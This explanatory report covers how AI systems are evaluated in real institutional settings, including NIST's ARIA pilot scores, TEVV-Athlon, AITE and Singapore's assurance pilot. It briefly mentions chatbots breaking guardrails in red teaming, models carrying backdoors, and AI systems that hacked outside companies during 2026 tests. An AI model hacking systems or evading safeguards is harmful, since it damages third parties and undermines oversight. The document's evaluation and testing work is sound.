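| Model testing, annotators' labels | (9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators' labels | Average of 8 items | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, questionnaire | (1.89 + 4.20) / 2 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming | Average of the two scores above | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators' labels | Average of 7 items | 3.56 |
| Field testing, questionnaire | Median of 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59 | 2.03 |
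| Field testing | Average of the two scores above | 2.80 |
| Overall | Maximum of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80 | 6.30 |

The published figures fit the rule, except that at these steps the median applies only to the field testers' questionnaire, while the annotators' labels for field testing fit an average. The overall score of 6.30 is the maximum of the three levels, which prevents good results at two levels from hiding a bad one at the third. An average would be 4.16.

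The averages lower down the tree can still hide a serious problem. Application B, which did the spoiler task, scored 5.40 for broken guardrails in red teaming. For an agency with confidential files, this may be the most important item in the whole tree, but it is only one of nine that annotators labelled, and their labels make up half of the red teaming score. If B had scored 10 for guardrails, the worst possible, and nothing else had changed, its red teaming score would have risen only from 3.55 to 3.80. Its overall score would have stayed at 4.29, which came from field testing.

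Despite its name, the index also doesn't quite measure how steady an application is across settings. One that scored 4 at every level would be steadier than one that scored 0, 0 and 4, but both would get 4 overall.

### Where the levels disagree

Each of the three applications had its worst result at a different level. The bracketed figures in the table are recalculated from the annotators' labels on the five items that all three levels share.

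| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 (0.72) | 2.88 (3.04) | 2.36 (2.13) | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 (2.29) | 3.55 (3.74) | 4.29 (2.88) | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 (6.30) | 3.39 (3.41) | 2.80 (2.84) | 6.30 |

The levels use different items, so part of the disagreement could come from what the evaluators asked. Model testing, for example, has no questionnaire because no person uses the application. When only the five shared items are counted, B's worst level changes from field testing to red teaming, but C still does much worse in model testing than at the other levels.

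B's high score in field testing came from the questionnaire. The testers' scores were 5.00 for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for spoilers. NIST used the median of these, which is 5.00. The average is 3.33, and using it would have given B a field testing score of 3.46 and an overall score of 3.55, with red teaming as its worst level. Both B's overall score and the level that seemed to need attention therefore depended on which of two reasonable methods was used to summarise a few answers.

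Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons for C's results. Users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. The first reason can't explain most of the gap, because the annotators' labels on the shared items fell from 6.30 in model testing to 2.84 in field testing. Chance may also have contributed, since C's high scores in model testing came from small samples.

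An institution considering C would need to know which explanation is right. If the script was unrealistic, the 6.30 may not matter much. But if C suggests nuts to people with allergies whenever they phrase a request in a certain way, the 19 field testers could easily never have used that phrasing. Reading the model testing conversations is the quickest way to find out, and the tree shows which items to look at first.

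Users can still miss problems, as the spoiler task suggests. In their questionnaire, field testers reported whether the application had revealed any spoilers, and B got the best possible score, 0. Annotators of the field testing conversations gave it 3.26 for broken guardrails. One likely reason for the difference is that people who haven't seen a series can't always tell that they have just learned its ending. Another is that annotators also counted permitted information that the application had withheld, which the questionnaire did not cover. Similarly, a survey of claimants would not reveal that a letter gave the wrong deadline, because they would not know it was wrong.

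### Why the scores do not rank the applications

NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications' scores are not meaningful, because each application does a different task. A's overall score is less than half of C's, but that doesn't show that A is the better application, since planning a trip may be easier than planning a meal around an allergy. The scores also have no measure of uncertainty, so nobody can tell how much they would change with a different group of 19 testers.

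Even if the tasks had been the same, the trees would not always produce a ranking. Under the definition that Greenberg and colleagues use, one tree ranks below another only if its score is as low or lower at every point. A has lower scores than B at all three levels, but in field testing it scored higher, and so worse, on addressing what the user had asked (2.57 against 1.67). Neither therefore ranks below the other. This is less convenient than a full ranking, but it suits buyers with different priorities.

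Some items also produced nearly identical scores for all three applications. In field testing, the scores for low-value information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, and in red teaming all three applications scored 4.69. Such similarity would be surprising in three products that do different tasks. The scores may therefore reflect how the annotators used the scale, or how the evaluators processed the labels, more than the applications themselves.

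### What the pilot established

The pilot showed that an evaluator can combine scripted tests, deliberate attacks and ordinary use in one structure, and can trace a high score back to the items that caused it. It also showed that the three levels can give different impressions of the same application. For example, an institution that ran only the scripted test on application C would have formed a very different view of it from one that ran only the field test. The samples were too small to show how often such differences occur.

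However, the pilot did not test AI in any institution's workflow. The field testers had no quotas, case files or supervisors, and nothing depended on their plans. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but NIST did not check whether they did. Everyone used a chatbot, so the results can't show uplift either. A tester might have planned an equally good trip with a map and a timetable. The pilot most resembles the simulated work among the benefits agency's methods, but it had no comparison group and used volunteers instead of the agency's staff.

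NIST says it needs both general and context-specific evaluations. Mark Przybocki, who heads its Information Access Division, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that the team chose impacts that could occur in many sectors, such as misinformation. Later versions are meant to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. NIST says ARIA is research and is not for certification or oversight.

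This is a fair defence of the pilot, because a new method is easier to try first on simple tasks that everyone understands. It is less convincing as an account of how ARIA will serve a particular institution. A hospital could adjust the scores to give more weight to broken guardrails, but conversations about television still wouldn't show whether its nurses check what a chatbot tells them. To learn that, the hospital would need to test the chatbot with its own tasks and staff.

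Most of NIST's planned changes would improve the measurement. It intends to explore giving some items more weight than others, calculate uncertainty, and cover a wider range of contexts. It will also match the questionnaires to the annotators' questions during the design stage. In the pilot, NIST decided which items counted towards validity after the testing, so the results could have influenced the choice.

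The benefits agency could already use ARIA's structure. It could write a script of common questions about payments, have some staff try to extract another claimant's address, and have volunteers use the chatbot to find out what evidence to send. It would then need to add what ARIA leaves out, such as appeals, the time caseworkers spend on corrections, and a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot.

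Schwartz and colleagues had scheduled the first full evaluation for spring 2025, but it does not appear to have taken place. In June 2026, the programme's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material from the pilot and a November 2024 workshop. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. The manual provides a method but no new results, as does the previous month's TEVV-Athlon draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

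## What can be standardised when every setting differs

NIST tested seven applications in its ARIA pilot but could not rank the three whose scores it published, because each did a different task. If all three had done the same task, NIST could have compared them, but a buyer with different work would have learned less from the result. Any attempt to standardise tests of AI in use faces this conflict, because fitting a test more closely to one institution makes it more informative there and less informative elsewhere. Choong and colleagues, who want evaluations to compare like with like, accept that this may be exceedingly difficult in practice because organisations tailor so many evaluations to their own work.

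### Splitting a score into its parts

The conflict is easier to analyse if a score is a sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + site effect + model-by-site effect + error

The model effect is how much better or worse a model does than the average model across all sites. The site effect is how much easier or harder a site is for every model than the average site. The model-by-site effect is how much better or worse a model does at a site than the model and site effects together would predict. Error is variation due to chance, such as which files happen to be in the test.

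Suppose two benefits agencies measure how often models A and B write a summary that omits nothing material. One agency mostly receives typed letters from claimants, while the other works from poor scans.

| | Typed letters | Scanned letters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Average | 82.5 | 67.5 | 75 |

If we ignore error for now, both model effects are zero, because both models average 75. The site effects are +7.5 for typed letters and −7.5 for scans. Model A's 90 is therefore 75 + 0 + 7.5 + 7.5, and its 60 is 75 + 0 − 7.5 − 7.5. For model B, the model-by-site effects have the opposite signs and cancel the site effects.

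Models A and B have the same average score, but each agency should still care which one it buys. A scores 15 points higher for the agency with typed letters, and B scores 15 points higher for the agency with scans, so either agency would buy the wrong model if it relied on the other's test.

Suppose instead that A had scored 90 and 70 at the two agencies, and B had scored 80 and 60. Scores now differ by 20 points between the agencies, more than the 15 in the table, but A leads by 10 points at both, so the model-by-site effect is zero. Either agency could choose between the models using the other's results, so a shared ranking can be useful even when scores differ widely between settings. Those differences matter more for deciding whether to use AI at all, since 90% might be good enough when 70% is not.

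The better of two systems in one setting is sometimes, but not always, better in another. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model was better than the original at all four health systems that ran both, so a test at any one of them would have been enough to identify the better version for the others. But Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index and scored slightly below it on Agents' Last Exam, although both benchmarks use real jobs.

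How far a buyer can trust a shared test to choose between two models depends on how large one model's average lead is compared with how much that lead varies across sites. Suppose the lead follows a normal distribution across sites, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the average lead is 3 points, the leading model is better at about 69% of sites. If the average lead is 12 points, it is better at about 98% of sites. Few buyers would then need a local test just to choose between the two.

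Chance can also produce what looks like a model-by-site effect. In the table, A is 15 points ahead on typed letters and 15 behind on scans, a swing of 30 points. If each score came from 100 files, the standard error of the swing would be about 8 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 20 files per score, the standard error would be about 19 points, and chance could explain the difference between the two agencies' results.

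### Six things a standard could fix

| What the standard fixes | Example | Does it survive a change of setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What "validation" means | Yes |
| The process of designing a test | Stating the decision before choosing the measures | Yes, but it leads to different tests |
| Scenario descriptions | The same headings for users, benefits, risks and metrics | The headings do; the contents carry over only to similar institutions |
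| Statistical reporting | Number of cases, confidence interval, model version | Yes |
| The test itself | The same 500 letters for every model | Only if model-by-site effects are small |
| A pass mark | At least 95% of drafts free of material errors | Rarely |

Shared definitions help in every setting. A supplier that writes "validated" when it has only checked its software against the contract will mislead a hospital as easily as a bank. NIST gives "red teaming" as an example of a term that people use inconsistently within AI and in ways that conflict with its use in other fields. But a standard can define only the general terms. Two agencies may agree on what validation is and still disagree about which facts in a claim are material.

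A process can be standardised across different settings because it specifies which decisions an institution should make but leaves the choices to the institution. This makes results harder to compare, since two agencies that follow the process faithfully will end up with different tests. Both may also choose poor measures, even if they follow the process.

Choong and colleagues list ten elements of a scenario that an evaluator should describe, from the sector and the users to the metrics. They argue that even healthcare and intelligence organisations could share their scenarios and general approach while keeping their data and results private. They consider it an open research question how similar two scenarios must be for a valid comparison. One way to investigate this would be to run the same few models through both scenarios and check whether the models rank in the same order, with similar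 gaps between their scores.

After vocabulary, statistical reporting is the easiest part of an evaluation to standardise, because a confidence interval means the same thing in every sector. A standard can't prescribe one formula, since the right one depends on whether an institution randomised individual letters or whole offices. But it can require evaluators to report which they randomised. Governments have already agreed on some evaluation practices. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the network that completed its first shared guidance in July, including Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States.

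A shared test works best for properties that stay the same wherever the model is used, such as dangerous knowledge. An evaluator can also easily specify what to test in a narrow system, because its inputs and outputs are limited. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) gives the example of software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. But a narrow system can still perform differently from one setting to another. Epic's sepsis model is just as narrow, and its accuracy varied widely between hospitals.

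In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who heads the company Axiomatic AI, argues that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to check them. He says closing the gap requires public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. He cites AI systems that hacked outside companies during tests in the summer of 2026, and an AI that produced mathematical results with proofs others could check. The argument is strong for hacking, which is dangerous whoever buys the model. It is weaker for claim summaries, because no formal proof can establish that a summary contains what a caseworker needs. Taylor also wants the tools built where the work happens, not only in laboratories.

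A common pass mark is the hardest standard to defend, because the harm from an error differs so much between settings. Suppose AI drafts save an agency $5 of staff time per letter. If a wrong letter costs $100 to correct, the drafts are worthwhile as long as they add fewer than 5 wrong letters per 100. If a wrong letter can lead to a family losing its home, and the agency values that harm at $1,000, the limit falls to 0.5 per 100.

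A pass mark for the average score could also let an agency buy a model that does poorly in its own setting. If the mark were 70, models A and B would both pass with 75, and the agency with scanned letters could buy A, which scores 60 on those letters. Common minimums make more sense for harms that are much the same everywhere, such as showing one person's records to another.

### The TEVV-Athlon framework

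NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2) standardises the process and leaves the tests to the organisation. It covers everything from simple statistical models to AI agents. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
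2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and builds the assessment.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the assessment.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It interprets the results so that they can support a decision.

The resulting assessment is called a TEVV-Athlon. NIST describes it as consisting of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes an example and practical guidance. The table below is a separate, invented example for the benefits agency's draft replies. In the table, an Event is an occasion for testing, a Tool is an instrument for recording what happens, and a Block is one measurable part of a larger concept.

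| Event | Tool | Block | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 500 old letters | Grading sheet | Wrong amounts, deadlines and rules | Accuracy |
| Practice letters with planted errors | Log of staff edits | Share of planted errors that staff catch | Over-reliance |
| 12-week trial | Timing software | Hours spent on writing, checking and later corrections | Productivity |
| 12-week trial | Appeals register | Successful appeals per 1,000 replies | Harm to claimants |

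One Event can supply several Blocks, as the trial does here, and one concept may need Blocks from several Events. A drop in accuracy during the replay would suggest a problem with the AI system. If accuracy held steady but staff caught fewer planted errors, the agency would look at staff training or workload instead.

A second agency could copy the table's structure and replace every entry. The two agencies could then discuss their methods easily, but to compare scores they would have to agree on at least one identical row, including the same letters and grading sheet. The framework's flexibility may also make it vague for unusual systems, and NIST asked commenters which kinds of evaluation it fails to address. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026.

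### Whether a flexible process becomes a checklist

Larry Marks, who advises companies on governance and risk, welcomes the draft but expects organisations to turn it into a checklist. In his experience with cybersecurity assessments, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Auditors want evidence, executives want results they can understand, and regulators want proof that controls exist. He considers each demand reasonable, but together they turn questions into checklist items.

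According to Marks, the draft discusses Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. It warns that tuning a system to a benchmark may reveal little about its real-world performance, and recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including real-world testing. Marks suggests that, before relying on a result, managers ask what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose these measures, what they did not test, and what assumptions or limitations affected the results.

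These are good questions, but staff could answer them by rote too. A commitment made before the test is harder to fake, because the decision then depends on the result and not just on a completed form. The benefits agency could write down that it will reject the drafts if more than 60 replies per 1,000 go out with a material error, which is its error rate without AI.

Marks bases his warning on his career, and the framework is too new for anyone to know how organisations will use it. Their decisions will be better evidence of that than their paperwork. If an institution evaluates 30 systems and never rejects, restricts or changes one, its evaluations are probably a formality, unless it screened the systems carefully beforehand. A checklist still has some value for an agency that would otherwise do nothing. Even a mechanical reminder to test scanned letters would have kept one of the agencies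 in the example from buying model A.

### The proposed international standard

NIST is also preparing a proposal for a formal standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The proposal is a "zero draft", which NIST writes with public input before a standards body begins its own work. NIST started the zero drafts project in March 2025 because people working on AI standards kept asking for faster standards and for contributions from a wider range of experts, two aims that conflict. From four possible topics for the pilot, it chose testing and evaluation, along with public documentation of models and datasets.

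The outline NIST published in July 2025 has five clauses, covering the standard's scope, its references to other standards, its definitions, the relationships between its concepts, and what an organisation needs to have in place. One appendix will work through examples, and another will catalogue methods. NIST says the main text will not prescribe methods in detail because the field is changing too fast. This is sensible for a document that takes years to write. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose so fast within about a year that a test written into such a document could be too easy by the time it was published.

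According to the outline, some objectives are too hard to define precisely enough to test, and testing may never fully settle heavily debated ethical questions. The more elements a system has, the more combinations an evaluator might want to check, so the outline calls for the standard to include advice on getting the most from a limited budget.

The proposal has a long way to go before it becomes a standard:

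1. NIST publishes a full draft and revises it after public comment.
2. NIST submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
3. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it to SC 42, the AI subcommittee run jointly by two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC.
4. If SC 42 accepts the proposal, its members negotiate the text by consensus.

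NIST does not expect to maintain the document after submitting it, and will have no more influence over the final standard than an ordinary contributor. The standard could therefore differ a good deal from NIST's draft.

The work is still at the first step. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a slide presentation by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, describes NIST as working to turn its outlines and the feedback into "concrete text". The documentation draft came out in July 2026, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) calls it the first document released in the project. On 30 July, a year after the testing outline came out, NIST's project page still listed only that outline for testing, and no full testing draft appears to have come out since.

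### What industry asked for

TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, praised NIST for offering a framework instead of prescribing methods, but also asked for many specifics, including red teaming as a core step for high-risk systems, monitoring after deployment, a scale for fault severity and a library of standard metrics. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, made eight requests on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. All eight also appear in TechNet's letter of the same date, so the two letters look more like one position than independent support.

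A requirement to attempt red teaming could apply in every setting, because each institution could choose its own attacks. A severity scale would be harder to standardise. A wrong date is trivial in a survey invitation but serious in a letter about an appeal, so the scale would have to account for how the text is used.

TechNet hopes its library of metrics will let organisations compare results from different suppliers. Shared definitions are necessary for this but not sufficient. If two agencies both report the share of summaries with a material omission, the agency with shorter files will probably have the lower figure whatever model it uses.

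The agencies could partly solve this by both testing the same reference model. Suppose model A scores 88 at one agency, where the reference model scores 80, and model B scores 84 at the other, where the reference scores 70. Model A has the higher score, but it beats the reference by only 8 points, while model B beats the reference by 14. If the gaps between models are about the same at both agencies, B is probably the better model. A model with downloadable weights would make a good reference because the agencies could keep using exactly the same version for years.

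The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, wants an appendix on general-purpose AI, whose capabilities and risks are harder to specify in advance than those of an X-ray classifier. It also asks NIST to distinguish models from systems, arguing that some risks "can only be meaningfully evaluated at the application layer". This position is convenient for developers because it leaves more of the testing to their customers, but it is also consistent with the evidence on how much instructions, tools and users can change results.

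Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public models, warns against treating NIST's four activities as the whole of evaluation. It would add exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact, among other activities. It also wants the standard to specify when organisations should repeat an evaluation, how they should report uncertainty and when they should retire a benchmark.

### Confidential files

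The benefits agency's best test data is its own claim files, which it can't give to an outside evaluator or another agency. On 27 March 2026, CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on data held by different organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the agreement's aim as rigorous evaluation even when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

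In such a test at the benefits agency, an outside evaluator might write a program that scores summaries. The agency would inspect the program, run it on real files on its own computers, and release only the totals. If twenty agencies ran the same program, the evaluator could estimate the model-by-site effects without reading any claims.

Totals can still reveal something about individuals. If the agency reports how many of 500 claimants have a psychiatric diagnosis, then reports the number again after removing one file, anyone who knows whose file it was can work out whether that person has a diagnosis. An evaluator who never sees the files also can't notice that the answer key is wrong or that half the pages are illegible, so someone inside the agency still has to check a sample. The agreement is for research whose results are meant to inform later voluntary standards.

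### Institutions without evaluators

The benefits agency needed 100 hours to grade 1,000 replies, one from the AI and one from staff for each of 500 letters. A small agency may not have that much time. Hugging Face recommends shared infrastructure and community platforms for organisations with few resources. Small institutions could also share the grading. If 20 agencies used the same grading sheet and each graded both replies to 25 letters, each would spend about 5 hours and together they would cover 500 letters.

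At an overall error rate of 8%, the combined sample has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, compared with about 11 points for one agency's 25 letters alone. However, the combined figure describes the average agency, and the agency with scanned letters may be far from average. It can use its own 25 letters as a rough check. An 8% error rate would produce about two errors, so if the agency finds seven, it should test more letters before relying on the shared result.

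### Frequent updates

NIST regards evaluation results as time-bound and wants evaluators to document the extent to which their findings may no longer apply as conditions change. A supplier's update to its model is one such change.

A standard could require each result to include the model version and a list of changes that call for a new test, rather than set one retesting interval for every institution. After a small update, the benefits agency might grade 100 new drafts. This would take its two graders about 10 hours in total, since they would have no staff replies to grade as well. That sample would probably reveal a rise in the error rate from 8% to 20%, but not a rise to 10%. Switching to a new kind of model, or allowing the system to send letters itself, would justify also repeating the simulation with staff.

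### Suppliers who tune to the test

A supplier that knows the test can raise its score without improving the product as much. Suppose a standard test covers the ten most common kinds of letter, which make up 60% of the agency's post, and a system handles 90% of letters correctly, both among these kinds and among the rest. The supplier tunes the system until it gets 98% of the common letters right, but its accuracy on the rest falls to 75%. The test score rises by 8 points, while accuracy across all letters falls to 88.8% (0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 75).

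Tuning isn't always harmful. If accuracy on the other letters had fallen only to 85%, overall accuracy would have risen to 92.8%. If the test were a fair sample of all the agency's letters, a supplier could hardly raise its expected score on fresh letters without getting better at the agency's work.

As with contamination, the main remedy is to keep the questions private. Kelley (2026) describes an example, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. But outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they never see, and Taylor wants tests to be public for a similar reason. Evaluators can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing the method, keeping the current questions secret, and releasing old questions when new ones replace them. Hugging Face also recommends benchmarks that change over time.

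### Singapore's pilot

Singapore tried the opposite approach to ARIA. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. The foundation reports on the pilot in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

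| | ARIA pilot | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What was under test | 7 text chatbots | 17 applications, including chatbots, summarisers, translators and agents |
| Tasks | Three everyday tasks that NIST chose | The application's real work |
| Tests | The same three levels for every application | Separate choices for each application |
| Output | Scores with a common structure | Case studies and general lessons |

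The ground rules excluded experiments that nobody intended to put into use and required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just its model. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five for outside users. A person remained involved in the process in 12 of the applications.

Most participants cared about accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their use, and unsafe content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content in applications for outside users. They mostly built test data for the particular use, and many added red teaming or simulated unusual cases. Their choices fit the distinction between the layers of a standard, since a ready-made test was acceptable where the harm was much the same everywhere, but not for deciding whether a medical summary was accurate enough.

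The foundation drew four practical lessons. Institutions should work out which risks matter in their own context, and should expect to create test data, because nobody already had the right dataset. They should also test intermediate steps as well as final outputs. In the benefits agency's first system, testing the steps would have shown that letters after page 30 never reached the model, while checking the summaries alone would have shown only that facts were missing. Finally, institutions should use language models as judges, since people can't grade everything, but calibrate them against human reviewers.

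The pilot provides useful evidence about how practitioners test real applications. It is much weaker evidence that their tests work, because it was meant to collect testing practices rather than compare test results with later performance. It also covered only technical testing, so it can't show whether the applications saved staff time or improved decisions.

Participants wanted industry standards for what to test and how, more automation, and an accreditation scheme for testers. The testing firms stood to gain business from accreditation, and AI Verify Foundation's stated aims for the pilot included laying the foundations of a viable market for outside testing. The request for shared methods is more credible, since each pair had to design its tests largely from scratch. Singapore EDB, the country's economic development agency, reports that a voluntary starter kit for testing generative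 AI applications has since drawn on the pilot's lessons.

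## What role NIST should have

Participants in Singapore's pilot wanted standard testing methods and a scheme to accredit testers. A body that is good at one may be a poor choice for the other, so the table separates five jobs that NIST could do and applies each to the benefits agency's AI-drafted letters.

| Role | What it could give the benefits agency | What NIST does now |
|---|---|---|
| Developing measurement methods | A way to work out how many offices a trial needs | Research on statistics, monitoring and field tests such as ARIA |
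| Writing guidance | A manual for running the trial | Voluntary guidelines, several of them still drafts |
| Keeping shared test data | A sealed set of scanned letters for comparing models | Three datasets in a programme launched in July 2026 |
| Running tests | NIST staff who test the agency's system | Tests of models, with a focus on national security |
| Certifying results | A certificate that the system is good enough | No certification of AI systems |

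NIST has clear legal authority to develop methods, write guidance and keep test data. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directs it to support standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, and allows it to support measurement research and produce datasets. It can also run tests, as it has with fingerprint software for decades, but only on systems that developers submit or that anyone can obtain. It has no power to approve or ban AI systems.

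NIST's AI centre has a weaker legal basis than NIST itself. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that Congress had not written the centre's responsibilities into law. The Commerce Department was therefore able to rename the centre and change its remit in 2025 without a vote in Congress.

NIST does not certify AI, but it does related work through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program, which checks whether testing laboratories are competent. For voting machines, NIST assesses the laboratories, the laboratories test the machines, and a separate federal commission certifies them.

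AI used in offices is probably not ready for certification. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide presentation, sorts topics by how ready they are for a standard. Terminology and testing methods are ready now. Evaluation datasets and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard) need more scientific work. The design of human-AI interaction for decision-making needs "significant foundational work". A certificate for the agency's letters would depend on the three less mature topics.

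### Guidance for agencies' own evaluations

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with over 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. NIST is to lead 31 of them and support 15 others. The plan sets priorities but doesn't give NIST new legal powers or money.

One action is to publish guidelines and resources that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves. This divides the work sensibly, because an agency knows its own files and staff, while NIST knows how to design a test. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed its draft on automated benchmarks and its reports on statistics and monitoring under this action. None of these explains how to run a trial with an agency's own staff. The ARIA manual and the drafts on the TEVV-Athlon and on uplift come closer, but NIST published them between August and November 2026, more than a year after the plan.

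Another action, even closer to the benefits agency's problem, is for NIST to lead efforts in particular fields, such as healthcare and energy, to develop national standards and "measure how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks". By March, NIST was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity. In healthcare, education and finance, it was still holding online discussions about what stops organisations from adopting AI.

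Such pilots would be most useful to institutions if they counted errors, such as wrong deadlines, as well as hours saved.

### The USAi agreement

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys shared services for the federal government. Its USAi platform lets agencies try out generative AI without each building its own infrastructure. More than 25 agencies were using it in June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026).

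On 18 March 2026, CAISI announced an agreement to help GSA evaluate the AI on this platform. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the partners aim to develop ways to measure performance, security and functionality "within real-world user workflows". They also plan guidelines for assessing systems before use and tools for measuring them once they are in use. In its announcement, GSA promises hands-on testing in federal workflows, help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and checklists that other agencies can use.

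This is the most direct commitment NIST's centre has made to testing AI where people use it. GSA also supplies things NIST lacks, including thousands of potential test users and some control over what the government buys.

No results from the agreement appear to have been published, so agencies have none to use when choosing a system. In late November, NIST's list of the centre's publications included the March announcement but no later item about USAi. Eight months is a short time to plan, run and report a good trial, so the work may be unfinished.

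The partners risk measuring whatever the platform already records. GSA says USAi provides dashboards and usage analytics to help agencies track performance and guide adoption. Usage figures can show that 900 caseworkers open a tool every day, but not whether their letters have fewer mistakes.

The platform could also make good trials unusually cheap. GSA could randomize the order in which the 16 new agencies join, as the benefits agency did with its offices. Within one agency, the software could give one model to half the staff and a different model to the rest.

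### Sealed test data from several fields

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July 2026. NIST keeps the test data sealed to prevent contamination. Testing was due to begin in August, according to the schedule in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

There are two ways to take part. A developer can submit a model and see how it compares with others on the same data. An institution can supply a dataset that outsiders can't access, together with a task, and NIST will measure leading models on it. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tasks, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of one unnamed example model:

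| Task | What the model receives | What it decides | Test items | Example model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Part of a diagram of electrical measurements | Whether it shows two dots, one or none | 641 | 0.27 (mean squared error) |
| Human genome | An image of a small region and a description of its variants | Whether all the variants are correct | 10,000 | 0.56 (average error rate) |
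| Public safety | Three frames from a video | Whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.07 (detection cost) |

Researchers currently tune quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons, by intuition and trial and error. A genome variant is a difference between a person's DNA and a reference genome. In all three tasks, lower scores are better.

The genome score averages two error rates, one for wrongly accepting variants and one for wrongly rejecting them. A model that accepted every variant would have error rates of 100% and 0%, which average to 0.50, so the example model's 0.56 is slightly worse than guessing. Its quantum dot score may also be worse than guessing, because a model that always gave each of the three answers a probability of one-third would score at most 0.22 if NIST averages the error over the three probabilities, as is usual. Readers can infer little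 about today's best models from these results, because the example is an open model from autumn 2025.

AITE uses data from real fields, but it doesn't test a workflow. In the public safety task, for example, the model looks at three frames and answers yes or no. The task leaves out what would happen next in an emergency control room, where an operator would see the alert among many others, decide whether to believe it, and perhaps send an ambulance. The score also combines missed events and false alarms using fixed weights, though false alarms might be a much bigger problem for a control room with two operators than for one with twenty.

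The same would be true if the benefits agency supplied 3,000 scanned letters and asked models to find the date by which a claimant must reply. The agency would learn which models read its scans best, which it could not learn from a generic benchmark. But it would not learn that its supplier passes on only 30 pages of each file, or that its caseworkers have stopped checking the summaries. AITE covers only the model, which is one of the four things the agency can test.

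NIST acknowledges this limit in its *FAQs*, where it warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks and says that a score is not an endorsement. It thinks some results may generalise once the programme has many more datasets.

The agency would also face practical obstacles. NIST protects the data as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material, but privacy law might still prevent the agency from handing over claimants' letters. NIST (2026) says in its road map that it will choose early datasets partly by how easy they are to add and by their likely impact. The programme will take very few at first, although NIST eventually wants hundreds, so a state agency with messy files could wait a long time.

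### Testing for national security

CAISI does a different kind of testing, which looks for dangerous capabilities in models. According to NIST, the centre also assesses foreign AI systems, including for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. It coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

The centre gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said in March that developers in such agreements give the centre access before and after release, and waive their terms of service so that it can try to defeat a model's safeguards. The centre shares its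 results with them confidentially.

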